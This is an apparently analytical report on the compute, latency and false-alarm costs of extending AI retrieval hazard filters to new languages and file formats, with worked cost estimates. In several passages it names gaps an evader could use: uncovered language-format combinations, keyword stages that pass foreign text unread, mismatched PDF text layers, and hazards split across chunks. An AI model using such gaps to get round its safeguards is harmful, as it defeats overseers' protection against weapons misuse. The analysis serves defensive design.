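# Costs of Extending Retrieval Hazard Filters to More Languages and File Formats

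## What a retrieval hazard filter does and what extending it involves

A retrieval hazard filter screens documents for dangerous content before an AI model reads them. It is used in systems where a language model can search the web, open pages and write an answer from what it finds. "Dangerous" here means only material that would help someone build a weapon, such as a working laboratory protocol for producing a pathogen. The great majority of pages a model opens contain no such material.

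A filter's coverage is the set of languages and file formats in which it can recognise hazardous content. Every filter reads some languages and formats better than others, and those it reads poorly or not at all are gaps. Closing a gap takes computing power, slows answers down, and produces false alarms, which are harmless documents that the filter flags. These false alarms affect people who work in the newly covered language or format.

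### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a veterinary researcher in Brazil asks an AI assistant how long avian influenza virus survives in raw milk and how different laboratories measured it. The model writes a few search queries, and a search engine returns links with short extracts. Software then fetches the promising documents: an English journal article, a Japanese institute's report in PDF, and a scanned Portuguese thesis.

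The system has to parse these files, or convert them to text, before a text classifier can score them. For the web article, this mostly means removing menus and code. The PDF is harder because its columns and tables have to come out in the right order. The scan needs optical character recognition, software that identifies letters in an image. Errors at this stage carry forward, so if the recognition software garbles the scanned thesis, the classifier scores the garbled text.

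The classifier is often a guard model, a typically small model trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe. It scores each document, or each piece of a long one, and the filter flags whatever scores above a set threshold. Everything else enters the answering model's context, the text available to it as it writes. The operator can redact the offending passage from a flagged document and pass the rest, or block the whole document. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers a biology-related query. An operator could do the same when the filter flags a search result, leaving the document itself unchanged.

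The model then reads what is left and may well search again. One question can lead to many searches, and each one adds the filter's latency to the user's wait for an answer.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same path into six stages, from external sources through indexing, retrieval and context assembly to the answer and its delivery. A hazard filter sits between retrieval and context assembly. The survey covers defences at that point, but against attackers who plant false facts or hidden instructions in documents, or who extract private records. Those attacks harm the user or the operator. A hazardous protocol may be accurate and exactly what the user wanted, so a defence that looks for signs of tampering is not designed to catch it.

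### Why filter pages that anyone can open

A developer might hope to do without the filter by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology documents that could bear on weapons. These models scored at chance level on one form of test of that knowledge and kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge.

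The researchers then supplied the missing knowledge along with the question. They took 1,000 abstracts from a public collection of biology papers that stands in for real weapons knowledge. Another model used them to write multiple-choice questions that a non-expert should find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well with the abstract in context. Filtering the training data gave almost no protection once the document was in the model's context, which is where a search tool puts documents.

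The experiment tested only small text models with no training in following instructions, and because each abstract contained the answer, the test was close to reading comprehension. It did not measure how much a retrieved protocol would help a novice at a laboratory bench. Still, a larger model seems unlikely to make worse use of a passage than these did.

One of two alternatives to the filter is circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model represents the unwanted knowledge. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data and given circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. None of the models withstood further training combined with the abstract, though that attack matters mainly where outsiders can retrain the model.

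An output filter checks the model's answer. If the model reads a dangerous Japanese report and explains it in English, the output filter can check the explanation in the language it probably handles best. This makes extending the retrieval filter to Japanese less valuable, at least for users who write in English. The output filter helps much less when the user also asks in Japanese, because both filters may then have the same gap. An agent can also act on a document, by writing code or placing an order, without showing its contents to anyone.

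### Recall, false alarms and precision

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Both depend on the threshold: lowering it raises recall and raises the false positive rate too. Neither measure answers the question that a reviewer faces with a flagged page on the screen, which is how likely the page is to be hazardous. That is precision, the share of flagged documents that are in fact hazardous, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all retrieved documents that are hazardous:

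precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In an invented example, 100 of one million retrieved pages are hazardous, a prevalence of 0.01%. The filter has 90% recall, so it catches 90 hazardous pages and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless pages. Precision is therefore 90 ÷ 5,090, or about 1.8%. About 98 of every 100 flagged pages are harmless, even though the filter's recall and false positive rate look respectable.

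Better recall hardly changes this. A filter that caught all 100 hazardous pages would still have a precision of only 2%. What moves precision is the false positive rate, and published figures for filters on conversations give some idea of what is achievable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier version. Those are shares of all traffic, but where hazardous traffic is very rare they come close to false positive rates. Carrying them over to retrieved pages is a guess, since the pages behind a scientific question are more technical than the average chat. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, they would give:

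| False positive rate | Harmless pages flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (invented) | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% (earlier system) | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% (needed for even odds) | about 90 | 50% |

The per-page false alarm rate also understates how often users encounter false alarms. If a query opens 20 harmless pages and each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but in practice they would cluster, with a virologist seeing them every day and a travel planner almost never.

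Published precision figures need careful reading for the same reason. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses and uses tools, reports 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision for the monitor that judges biology conversations. The test set consisted of deliberately hard cases, including earlier jailbreaks and borderline dual-use questions. The two figures imply a false positive rate of 46% if half of those cases were hazardous, or 11% if a fifth were. None of these figures describes ordinary traffic, and the 64.7% can't be used to estimate the precision of a filter when only one page in ten thousand is hazardous.

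### What a new language or format requires

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for training data, in which the first stage checks every document using little compute and sends only doubtful cases to a second stage that uses more. The first stage looks for keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords pass without further review, and over 90% did. The rest go to a classifier trained on 198,184 documents, including hazardous-topic and ordinary biology texts that experts had labelled.

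When that design is applied to Japanese, a page with no English keywords passes the first-stage keyword check whatever it contains, so it never reaches the classifier. The same thing can happen in any cascade. If the second-stage model handles fifty languages but the first stage handles only ten of them, the second stage adds nothing in the other forty.

A new language needs training data, or at least evidence that training in other languages carries over to it. The harmless examples matter as much as the hazardous ones, because they train the classifier to distinguish a textbook from a hazardous protocol. Expert labelling is expensive. The public collection behind *Deep Ignorance*, with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

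It also needs more separate test data than one might expect. If a filter flags 5 of 1,000 harmless pages, its measured false positive rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Across a million harmless pages, that range means 2,000 to 12,000 false alarms. Recall is even harder to estimate because hazardous documents are scarce. If a filter catches 45 of 50, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

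Then there is the threshold. A score of 0.8 need not mean the same thing in Thai as in English, and a pooled test can hide the difference. OpenAI set the threshold of its first-stage biology classifier so that recall was at least 95% on a sample resembling production traffic. Suppose 95% of the relevant items in such a sample were in English, with a recall of 97%, and the other 5% were in other languages, with a recall of 57%. The pooled figure would be exactly 95%. (OpenAI gives no breakdown by language, so this is arithmetic and no finding about its system.)

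Finally, disputed flags need a reviewer who can read the language and knows enough biology or chemistry to judge the document. For many languages, few people can do both.

Supporting a new format has fewer requirements than supporting a new language: a parser, and a classifier that can use the parser's output. The classifier matters because a parser may extract a table's words but lose its rows, or return a diagram as an image that a text classifier cannot score. Coverage also depends on the combination of language and format, since character recognition that works on scanned English may fail on scanned Thai. A filter can therefore handle Thai web pages and English scans but still miss hazards in Thai scans. Running costs vary by combination too, depending on the price of parsing and on the token premium, which is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its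 English version needs.

### Content the filter cannot read

Every filter will encounter files outside its coverage, and the operator has to choose whether to let them through or block them by default. Letting unread content through gives a recall of zero and a false positive rate of zero for that content, while blocking it gives 100% for both. If one in 10,000 scanned Thai documents is hazardous, letting them all through misses that one, and blocking them all withholds the 9,999 harmless ones too.

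Extending the filter can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on the operator's default for documents the filter can't read. If the operator has been letting Thai scans through, a filter that reads them will introduce new false alarms, but if the operator has been blocking them, the same filter will give Thai readers most of their documents back. Anyone estimating the cost of an extension should therefore know which default is in place.

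Letting through content that the filter cannot read is safe enough when the main model cannot read it either. The worrying combinations of language and format are those the model reads well and the filter does not. There may be many of these when the main model is a capable multilingual one that also accepts images, and a person trying to get around the filter would look for them first.

Neither default works unless the system detects that it has failed to read something. An empty parse is easy to detect, but a classifier given text in a language it handles poorly still returns a score, often a low one, and the page then passes as harmless. The operator ends up letting the content through without having decided to. A language detector and a check on the quality of the parsed text would at least make this an explicit choice.

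### What developers disclose about screening search results

Very little about these filters is public. The clearest statement is in the ChatGPT agent card, where OpenAI wrote that its two-stage monitor covers all of the agent's traffic and scans user messages, "external tool calls" and the final output. "External tool calls" could mean only the requests that the model sends to a search engine, or also the text that comes back. OpenAI also describes the second stage as classifying generated responses, so a retrieved page may affect the monitor's decision only through the response it leads to.

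Later cards are less specific on this point. In July 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 results on a set of hard cases, with a recall of 87.7% on biology prompts, 89.7% on generations and 94.8% overall, but no separate figures for retrieved documents or any language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a misuse monitor that covers "prompts and generations" and scans "messages in the conversation". Search results may count as messages, since many chat systems store them that way, but the description of the monitor does not specify this or mention languages or file formats.

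Anthropic's wording is similarly broad. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor model inputs and outputs in real time, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) repeats the phrase. A retrieved page is literally an input, but neither description treats it separately. The contents list of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes sections on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) for coding, computer use and browsing, but none on screening that material for hazardous knowledge. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. This is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards.

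The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, published a taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. Its tables of technical safeguards also lack a separate entry for screening retrieved documents. The taxonomy does cover training-data filtering, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and custom classifiers, and it lists false positives and latency among their limitations.

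None of this shows that developers leave search results unscreened. OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers, and Anthropic published its 2025 report in redacted form. A list of the languages a filter cannot process would help anyone trying to get past it. But outsiders currently cannot look up the recall or false positive rate of any of these companies' filters on retrieved documents, in English or any other language. They have to start from figures for prompts and answers.

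## Estimating the added computing cost and delay

Most of the running cost of a wider filter depends on how many tokens the guard model has to read and how many pages other software has to turn into text first. Adding a language mostly raises the token count, and adding a format mostly raises the page count. An operator can estimate both before building anything. Nearly all published speeds come from chat prompts or general document parsing, so applying them to retrieved documents takes some care and a few extra steps of arithmetic.

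### Token premiums

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own tokenizer. A language's token premium (the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number it takes in English) therefore varies between guard models. At a premium of 2, a guard model processes twice as many tokens as it would to screen the same content in English.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured premiums on seven tokenizers of models in wide use in 2026. The test texts were 1,997 sentences of English news with professional translations into 124 other languages and regional varieties. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English. The median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many, depending on the tokenizer. (The median covers six tokenizers, because Serval measured Claude's only in French and Chinese.)

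| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Claude 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |

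No tokenizer here is consistently efficient across languages. Mistral's has the lowest premium for French and by far the highest for Khmer. Hindi needs a third more tokens than English on Gemma 3 and four and a half times as many on Qwen3. The relevant row for a filter is the guard model's tokenizer, which may differ from the main model's. Developers usually build a guard model by further training an open model, so the guard has that model's tokenizer and premiums.

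A premium also doesn't measure how finely a tokenizer splits English. Claude's tokenizer split the English news texts into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. One guard can therefore cost over 50% more per document than another with the same premium and price per token, so Serval recommends comparing prices per document.

A language's premium depends on the kind of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted tokens in 120 short texts that teach beginners to debug Python code. Bengali had a premium of 1.56 on GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 on those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. The translations kept error names and code in English, which lowered the premium. Counting only the texts written mostly in Bengali script raised the GPT-4o premium on the longest ones from 1.50 to 1.79. Scientific papers also keep gene names, formulas and units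 in Latin letters, so their premiums may well be lower than those of news in the same language.

Legal prose, by contrast, seems to raise the premium. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found a premium of 3.1 for Yoruba on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while Roy and colleagues had found 2.4 with the same OpenAI tokenizer. Amharic's premium was 6.8 even with that tokenizer, the newest commercial one in the comparison.

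Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, also warns that a tokenizer without support for a script may replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token, making the count far too low. For a filter, this is worse than a measuring error because the guard model doesn't receive the original words. An unusually low token count for a language is therefore worth checking.

Operators can measure the premium themselves, rather than rely on published figures, by running the guard's tokenizer over a few dozen abstracts that exist in both English and the new language. This takes minutes on a laptop because the guard model itself doesn't have to run.

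### How longer sequences raise the cost

A standard language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A guard with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 billion operations per token, and a premium of 2 doubles that work for a document. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, grows faster. In its usual form, its operations rise with the square of the number of tokens. Serval estimates that attention operations increase by a factor of 1.85 to 2.5 for premiums of 1.36 to 1.58, and notes that attention is only one component of the total.

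Longer sequences also take up more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds French text equivalent to only 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English. Guard models often have smaller windows. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters from the chip maker NVIDIA, trained on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. It may accept longer ones, but an operator would have to test how well it judges them.

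A scientific PDF soon exceeds 8,000 tokens. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues describe a model that turns page images into text, and its median output was about 1,300 tokens a page. At that rate a 12-page English paper comes to 15,600 tokens, and the operator has to split it. The number of pieces is

pieces = (premium × English tokens − overlap) ÷ (room per piece − overlap), rounded up

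The overlap is text that two neighbouring pieces share, so that the cut doesn't fall in the middle of an instruction. Suppose each piece has room for 6,000 tokens after the guard's own instructions, and the overlap is 500 tokens. The English paper then needs 3 checks, or 6 at a premium of 2. In Khmer, it needs 7 with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 41 with Mistral's.

Splitting limits the attention computation, because the squared growth happens only within each piece and the total rises in proportion to the premium. But it makes hazards harder for the guard to detect. A paper may list its materials on page 2 and give the procedure on page 9, and the two pieces might not look alarming separately. More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm, just as more pages per query do. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, and again assuming independent errors, a harmless paper has a 0.3% chance of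 being flagged with 3 pieces and a 4% chance with 41.

### Translating first or classifying in the original language

An operator with a good English classifier might prefer to translate everything into English without changing the classifier. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes such a system for 132 languages. A language detector sends English text straight to the safety model and sends all other text through a translation model first. The safety model has 3 billion parameters and writes a short assessment before labeling the text.

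Translating documents before classifying them allows one classifier to serve every language, with one threshold and one set of labelled examples, but the translator has to generate the whole document. A model can process thousands of input tokens in parallel, but it normally generates output tokens one at a time, with a full pass through its parameters for each, so generating text is slower and costs more than reading it.

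A rough comparison shows how much this matters. Let reading one token cost 1 unit and writing one cost 5, an assumed ratio, and let the translator and the guard be of equal size. For a language with a premium of 2 on both models, and for each token of English content:

- Classifying in the original language costs 2 units, for reading 2 tokens.
- Translating first costs 8 units: 2 for reading the original, 5 for writing the English, and 1 for the guard to read it.

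Translating text before classifying it takes less compute than classifying it directly only when the guard's tokenizer is very inefficient for the language. If Khmer has a tokenization premium of 14.32 on the guard and 2.43 on the translator, direct classification takes 14.32 units of compute and translation takes 8.43. Even then, switching to a guard built on the tokenizer with the lower premium would be better, because it would take 2.43 units.

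The delay is also larger. Rangapur and colleagues measured 321 to 333 tokens per second when the standard version of their 4-billion-parameter model transcribed a page on one B200, a current NVIDIA data-centre GPU. At that speed, a translator would need about 4 seconds for a page of 1,300 tokens. It could translate the 12 pages of a paper in parallel, with some loss of consistency between them, but the classifier can't start on a page until it has been translated. Heavy optimisation raised the transcription model's speed to about 4,700 tokens per second. Part of that gain came from a small helper model that guesses the next tokens, which is probably harder in a translation than in a copy of a printed page.

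Upadhayay and Behzadan do not report how much delay X-Guard adds, but they say it needs substantial computing resources and call it a proof of concept. Its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the other languages, and they attributed the low scores in several languages to translation failures. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard, reads the original text instead of a translation. X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 in Hindi (85.0% to 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% to 75.0%) but lower in French (70.4% to 87.2%) and Spanish (70.8% to 80.6%).

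The test texts were short model answers translated from English by Google's translation service. That probably favours X-Guard, which translates them back, so it could do worse in a like-for-like comparison on scientific text originally written in other languages.

The opposite route does not require a large model. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. A multilingual embedding model from OpenAI turns the text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and a very small classifier scores the list. The training data contained almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so the filter relies on the embeddings to place similar meanings close together across languages. This worked less well for Tamil than for the local mix of English with other languages. The filter's F1 score,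 which combines precision and recall, was 66.6 for Tamil and 88.1 for the mix.

On cost alone, classifying documents in their original language is the better default. Translating them first makes more sense for a rare language in which no guard performs acceptably, or when the system already translates documents for the user, so that producing the English text takes no extra computing.

### Measured speeds of guard models

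*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the widest set of timings. It presents a safety test in 13 language settings, based on national AI rules. Zhao and colleagues timed ten open guards and two versions of their own guard, BabelGuard, on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and averaged the time per item over the BABELSAFE test and six others. Singh and colleagues timed guards on one H100, a newer GPU, with one request at a time. The recall column below covers only the plainest unsafe questions in the BABELSAFE test.

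| Guard model | Time per check | Hardware | Recall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 0.021 s | A100 | 35% | Zhao and colleagues |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 0.055 s | A100 | 83% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.111 s | A100 | 34% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.279 s | A100 | 30% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.330 s | A100 | 44% | Zhao and colleagues |
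| BabelGuard 7B | 1.460 s | A100 | 99% | Zhao and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13.263 s | A100 | 94% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, text | 0.044 s | H100 | – | Singh and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B, text | 0.033 s | H100 | – | Singh and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B, image and text | 0.076 s | H100 | – | Singh and colleagues |

The slowest guard takes more than 600 times as long as the fastest, and model size explains little of the difference. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 0.225 seconds, and a model thirteen times as large took only 50% longer. The amount of text a guard writes matters far more. BabelGuard 7B writes a label, the rule that the text breaks and a reason, whereas the 1.5B version writes one word.

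The recall figures are not a sufficient basis for choosing a guard. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard on material from the same benchmark, and they included the relevant rule with each question they gave to BabelGuard 7B and gpt-oss-safeguard. None of the tests used weapons protocols. But the fastest guard missed two thirds of the plainest cases, which is a reason not to base the budget on the lowest latency in the table.

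The two latencies listed for Llama Guard 4 differ by a factor of six. The hardware, serving software and test texts all changed between the two measurements, so the cause of the gap is unknown. An operator who plans with a published latency could easily be wrong by that much in either direction.

Long documents widen the error. These tests used questions and answers, which are typically far shorter than a paper, though the latency table in *BABELSAFE* does not list input lengths. On a GPU assumed to sustain 400 trillion operations per second, a guard with 4 billion parameters would need 1.6 trillion operations, or about 4 milliseconds, to read a 200-token prompt. Fixed overhead and the time to write the label would then account for almost all of the 33 milliseconds measured for Nemotron.

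Under the same assumptions, a 5,200-token piece of a paper takes about 104 milliseconds to process. Adding 30 milliseconds of overhead brings each check to about 0.13 seconds, four times the published figure. The paper needs three checks, which take 0.4 seconds in total, so an estimate that counted the published latency once per document would be too low at 0.03 seconds.

LionGuard 2's delay is easier to estimate for long documents because Tan and colleagues report its speed in tokens. They give about 300 tokens per second for the whole system on one CPU, but only about 250 for the embedding step alone. Both figures can't be right, since the system can't run faster than one of its steps. At either speed, a 12-page paper would take around a minute, or two minutes at a premium of 2. That speed is fine for chat messages but far too slow for a research session, unless the operator sends many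 pieces to the embedding model at once, which the researchers say would raise the speed well beyond these figures.

### Text layers, scans and page images

File formats differ in how much processing they need before a guard can check their text. A PDF exported from a word processor or typesetting program needs the least. It has an embedded text layer, which records the characters and their positions on the page, and ordinary software can extract this layer without an AI model. The extracted text contains the words, but columns and rows may be scrambled because the layer doesn't record which characters form a heading or a table.

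A scan has only an image, and the parser for it today is often a small model that looks at the page and writes out its text. Rangapur and colleagues report that their parser, OCRia-1, handles 10.21 pages per second on one B200. It reaches that rate only with 64 pages in progress at once, and each page then takes longer. Dividing the number of pages in progress by the pages finished per second gives the average time per page:

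| Pages in progress | Pages per second | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.5 s |
| 8 | 7.42 | 1.1 s |
| 16 | 8.67 | 1.8 s |
| 32 | 9.77 | 3.3 s |
| 64 | 10.21 | 6.3 s |

At the highest load, one page in ten took 9.6 seconds or more. Going from 8 pages at once to 64 raises output by little more than a third and makes each page take nearly six times as long, so an operator who cares about waiting time would accept a speed well below the maximum. OCRia-1 is also unusually fast. With 8 pages in progress, the four other parsers in the comparison processed between 1.95 and 4.75 pages per second.

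At full load, one GPU processes about 36,800 pages an hour. At an assumed rental price of USD 5 an hour, the computing cost is 14 cents per thousand pages. If the GPU processes one page at a time, the cost rises to 69 cents per thousand. A commercial service has to charge more because its price must also cover idle machines, staff and profit.

A parser that generates text can fall into a loop, repeating a word or a line until it hits its length limit. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *DharmaOCR* that one looping page can nearly double the GPU time for a whole group of requests, because it occupies memory that the others need. They trained two parsers, mostly on Brazilian Portuguese pages, to avoid such loops, and reduced the rate to 0.4% in the larger parser and 0.2% in the smaller. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one loop in 480 pages is still 85% with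 the larger parser and 62% with the smaller. An operator can cut the parser off after a few seconds, but must then apply the default for unread content, because the filter hasn't read the page.

The third option is to skip the parser and give the page image to a guard that accepts images. Singh and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for an image with text, which would come to 36 seconds for 480 pages processed one after another on one GPU. Their guard takes one image at a time, so it would judge each page alone. The test images were not dense scientific pages. OCRia-1 uses about 3,900 tokens to represent a high-resolution page image, and its transcription scores improved with more image tokens. A guard given a coarser image may miss quantities in a protocol's small print.

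An advantage of image tokens is that their number depends on the image's resolution, not the page's language. A text guard reads about 1,300 tokens for an English page and 3,900 for the same page in a language with a premium of 3. Above that premium, the image is the shorter input, even at high resolution. Only a test can show whether a guard can read Khmer print in an image.

Audio would follow the same pattern as scans. The Nemotron guard doesn't accept audio, so the filter would need a transcript. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens in English, which is less than the 12-page paper. Classifying the transcript would cost almost nothing, so nearly all the expense would be for transcription, at the provider's price per minute.

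### One research session worked through

Suppose a user asks for a literature review and the model opens 40 scanned PDFs of 12 pages each, or 480 pages. At 1,300 tokens a page, they contain 624,000 tokens in English. In a language with a premium of 2, the same content takes 1,248,000 tokens.

The example assumes that a hosted parsing service charges either USD 1.50 or USD 10 per thousand pages, so the 480 pages cost USD 0.72 or USD 4.80. An operator who runs its own parser at 10 pages a second needs 48 seconds of GPU time. In the second language, that could rise to 96 seconds because the parser has to output twice as many tokens, but a service that charges by the page would charge the same amount.

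For classification, the example uses a guard with 4 billion parameters and the estimate of 0.13 seconds per piece. The English papers come to 120 pieces and take 16 seconds of GPU time, and the others come to 240 pieces and take 32 seconds. These figures leave out the overlap between pieces, which adds less than a tenth. At USD 5 per GPU hour, classification costs 2 cents for the English papers and 4 cents for the others.

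| | English | Premium of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 624,000 | 1,248,000 |
| Parsing at USD 1.50 per thousand pages | USD 0.72 | USD 0.72 |
| Parsing at one cent a page | USD 4.80 | USD 4.80 |
| Parsing, GPU time on own hardware | 48 s | up to 96 s |
| Classification, GPU time | 16 s | 32 s |
| Classification at USD 5 per GPU hour | USD 0.02 | USD 0.04 |

Serval quotes Google's price for input to Gemini 3.1 Pro as USD 2 per million tokens, for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. At that price, it would cost USD 1.25 for a main model to read the English papers once, in several smaller prompts. Classification adds under 2% to that cost. Parsing adds more than half of that cost at the lower parsing price, and almost four times that cost at the higher one.

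The language premium is large as a ratio but comes to only 2 cents here, and most of the added cost comes from the format. That ranking depends on the guard, however. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard took 13 seconds per check. At that speed, the 120 English pieces would take 27 minutes of GPU time and the 240 pieces would take 53 minutes. At the same assumed USD 5 an hour, they would cost USD 2.21 and USD 4.42, so the second language would add more than USD 2 to the session. Better serving software would reduce these figures considerably, as would a cascade that sends only the doubtful pieces to the slow guard.

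### Waiting time is a separate sum

The table shows total computing work, but users notice only the part that delays the answer. Suppose the model opens the 40 papers in eight rounds of five, with each new search depending on the contents of the previous batch. On one GPU, the 60 pages in each round take about 6 seconds to parse, or closer to 10 for the slowest pages, and then 2 seconds to classify. The eight waits add up to about a minute. Opening all 40 papers at once would cause a similar total delay, but in a single pause.

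Adding GPUs shortens the delay but increases the total GPU time. If the operator spreads each round over ten GPUs, every GPU gets 6 pages and finishes in about a second. Parsing then delays the session by 8 seconds instead of 48. The ten GPUs use 80 GPU-seconds in total, two thirds more than before, because each one runs less efficiently with only a few pages. A large service can easily accept this increase because the same GPUs serve other users between rounds, but a small operator with one machine doesn't have this option.

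A useful estimate of the delay therefore goes round by round, and takes the slowest document in each:

added wait = sum over rounds of the longest (extra parsing time + classification time)

This assumes that the model needs every document before it continues. If it can start on the English article while the filter is still processing the scanned thesis, much of the delay disappears. But one looping page can hold up a whole round, and an average can hide that delay, so the operator should look at the slowest tenth of documents as well as the mean.

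### Which parsing costs belong to the filter

Parsing is an added cost of the filter only where the system would not have done it anyway. If the main model reads text, the system has to convert those scans to text with or without the filter. The filter then uses the same output, so it adds only the 2 to 4 cents of classification and 16 to 32 seconds of GPU time to the session.

If the main model looks at page images directly, the parser runs only for the filter, so the full USD 0.72 or USD 4.80 is an added cost. Using existing text layers can reduce this. If 336 of the 480 pages had a text layer and the other 144 were scans, the filter would need the parser only for the scans, at USD 0.22 or USD 1.44 and about 14 seconds. But the filter would then check the text layer while the main model reads the image, and the two may not match. An old scan may have a poor text layer from earlier character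 recognition, and someone trying to get a document past the filter can put harmless text behind a page that shows something else. Comparing the text layers of a small random sample of pages with a proper parse would show how common mismatches are, but it would not stop someone determined to evade the filter.

A model may open a 12-page paper and read only the abstract and the results. A filter that screens the whole file then uses computing time on pages the model never reads. Screening only the pages the model requests avoids this, but causes more frequent, shorter waits.

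The added cost also depends on how the operator handled scans before. If scans used to go unchecked to a model that reads images, the filter adds the expense of parsing them. If the operator used to block scans, the main model's reading of those pages is also a new expense, as is the parsing that a text-only model needs. This spending gives users access to documents they could not get before, so charging all of it to the filter would overstate the extension's cost.

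## Measuring false alarms in each language

A filter's false positive rate in English does not reliably predict its rate in Hindi or Thai. The guard model's training data may include few harmless texts in the new language, or the model may give all texts in that language higher scores. An operator therefore needs a separate rate for each language before deciding whether an extension is worth its false alarms. Nearly all published rates come from guard models that classify short prompts or posts. These rates show how the errors arise and how common they can become, but operators still need to measure the rate on retrieved documents.

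### How a new language produces false alarms

The clearest case is HaloGuard, a pair of open guard models from Astroware AI with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a guard trained only on English missed many harmful prompts in other languages. In an early design, the developers translated the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones. Non-Latin scripts therefore appeared almost only in harmful text, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence.

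A team adding Japanese to a retrieval filter could easily repeat this mistake. The team would lack hazardous examples in Japanese, so it would translate those first, and it might not think ordinary Japanese pages were worth collecting.

Unfamiliar text can also set off filters that use no training examples. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that attacks are less predictable than ordinary writing. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites a test in which such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

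Translating training data can also cause false alarms. Developers often translate labelled English examples and keep the labels, but a translation can soften a harmful request so much that it becomes harmless. If the example is still labelled "unsafe", the guard learns to flag harmless text. Mustafa and Wu report that one project found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations, and that this fell to 12% after language models and people revised them.

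In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) checked a safety dataset in nine languages for labels that changed in translation. They translated each text back into English and discarded it if an English guard labeled the result differently from the original. This doesn't require a guard that works in Thai, for example, but a fluent back-translation can hide a bad Thai sentence.

HaloGuard's developers had trouble with translation checks in the languages where they were most needed. A language model that compared translations with their originals rejected 29 of 30 harmful Amharic prompts, although manual review found the translations accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

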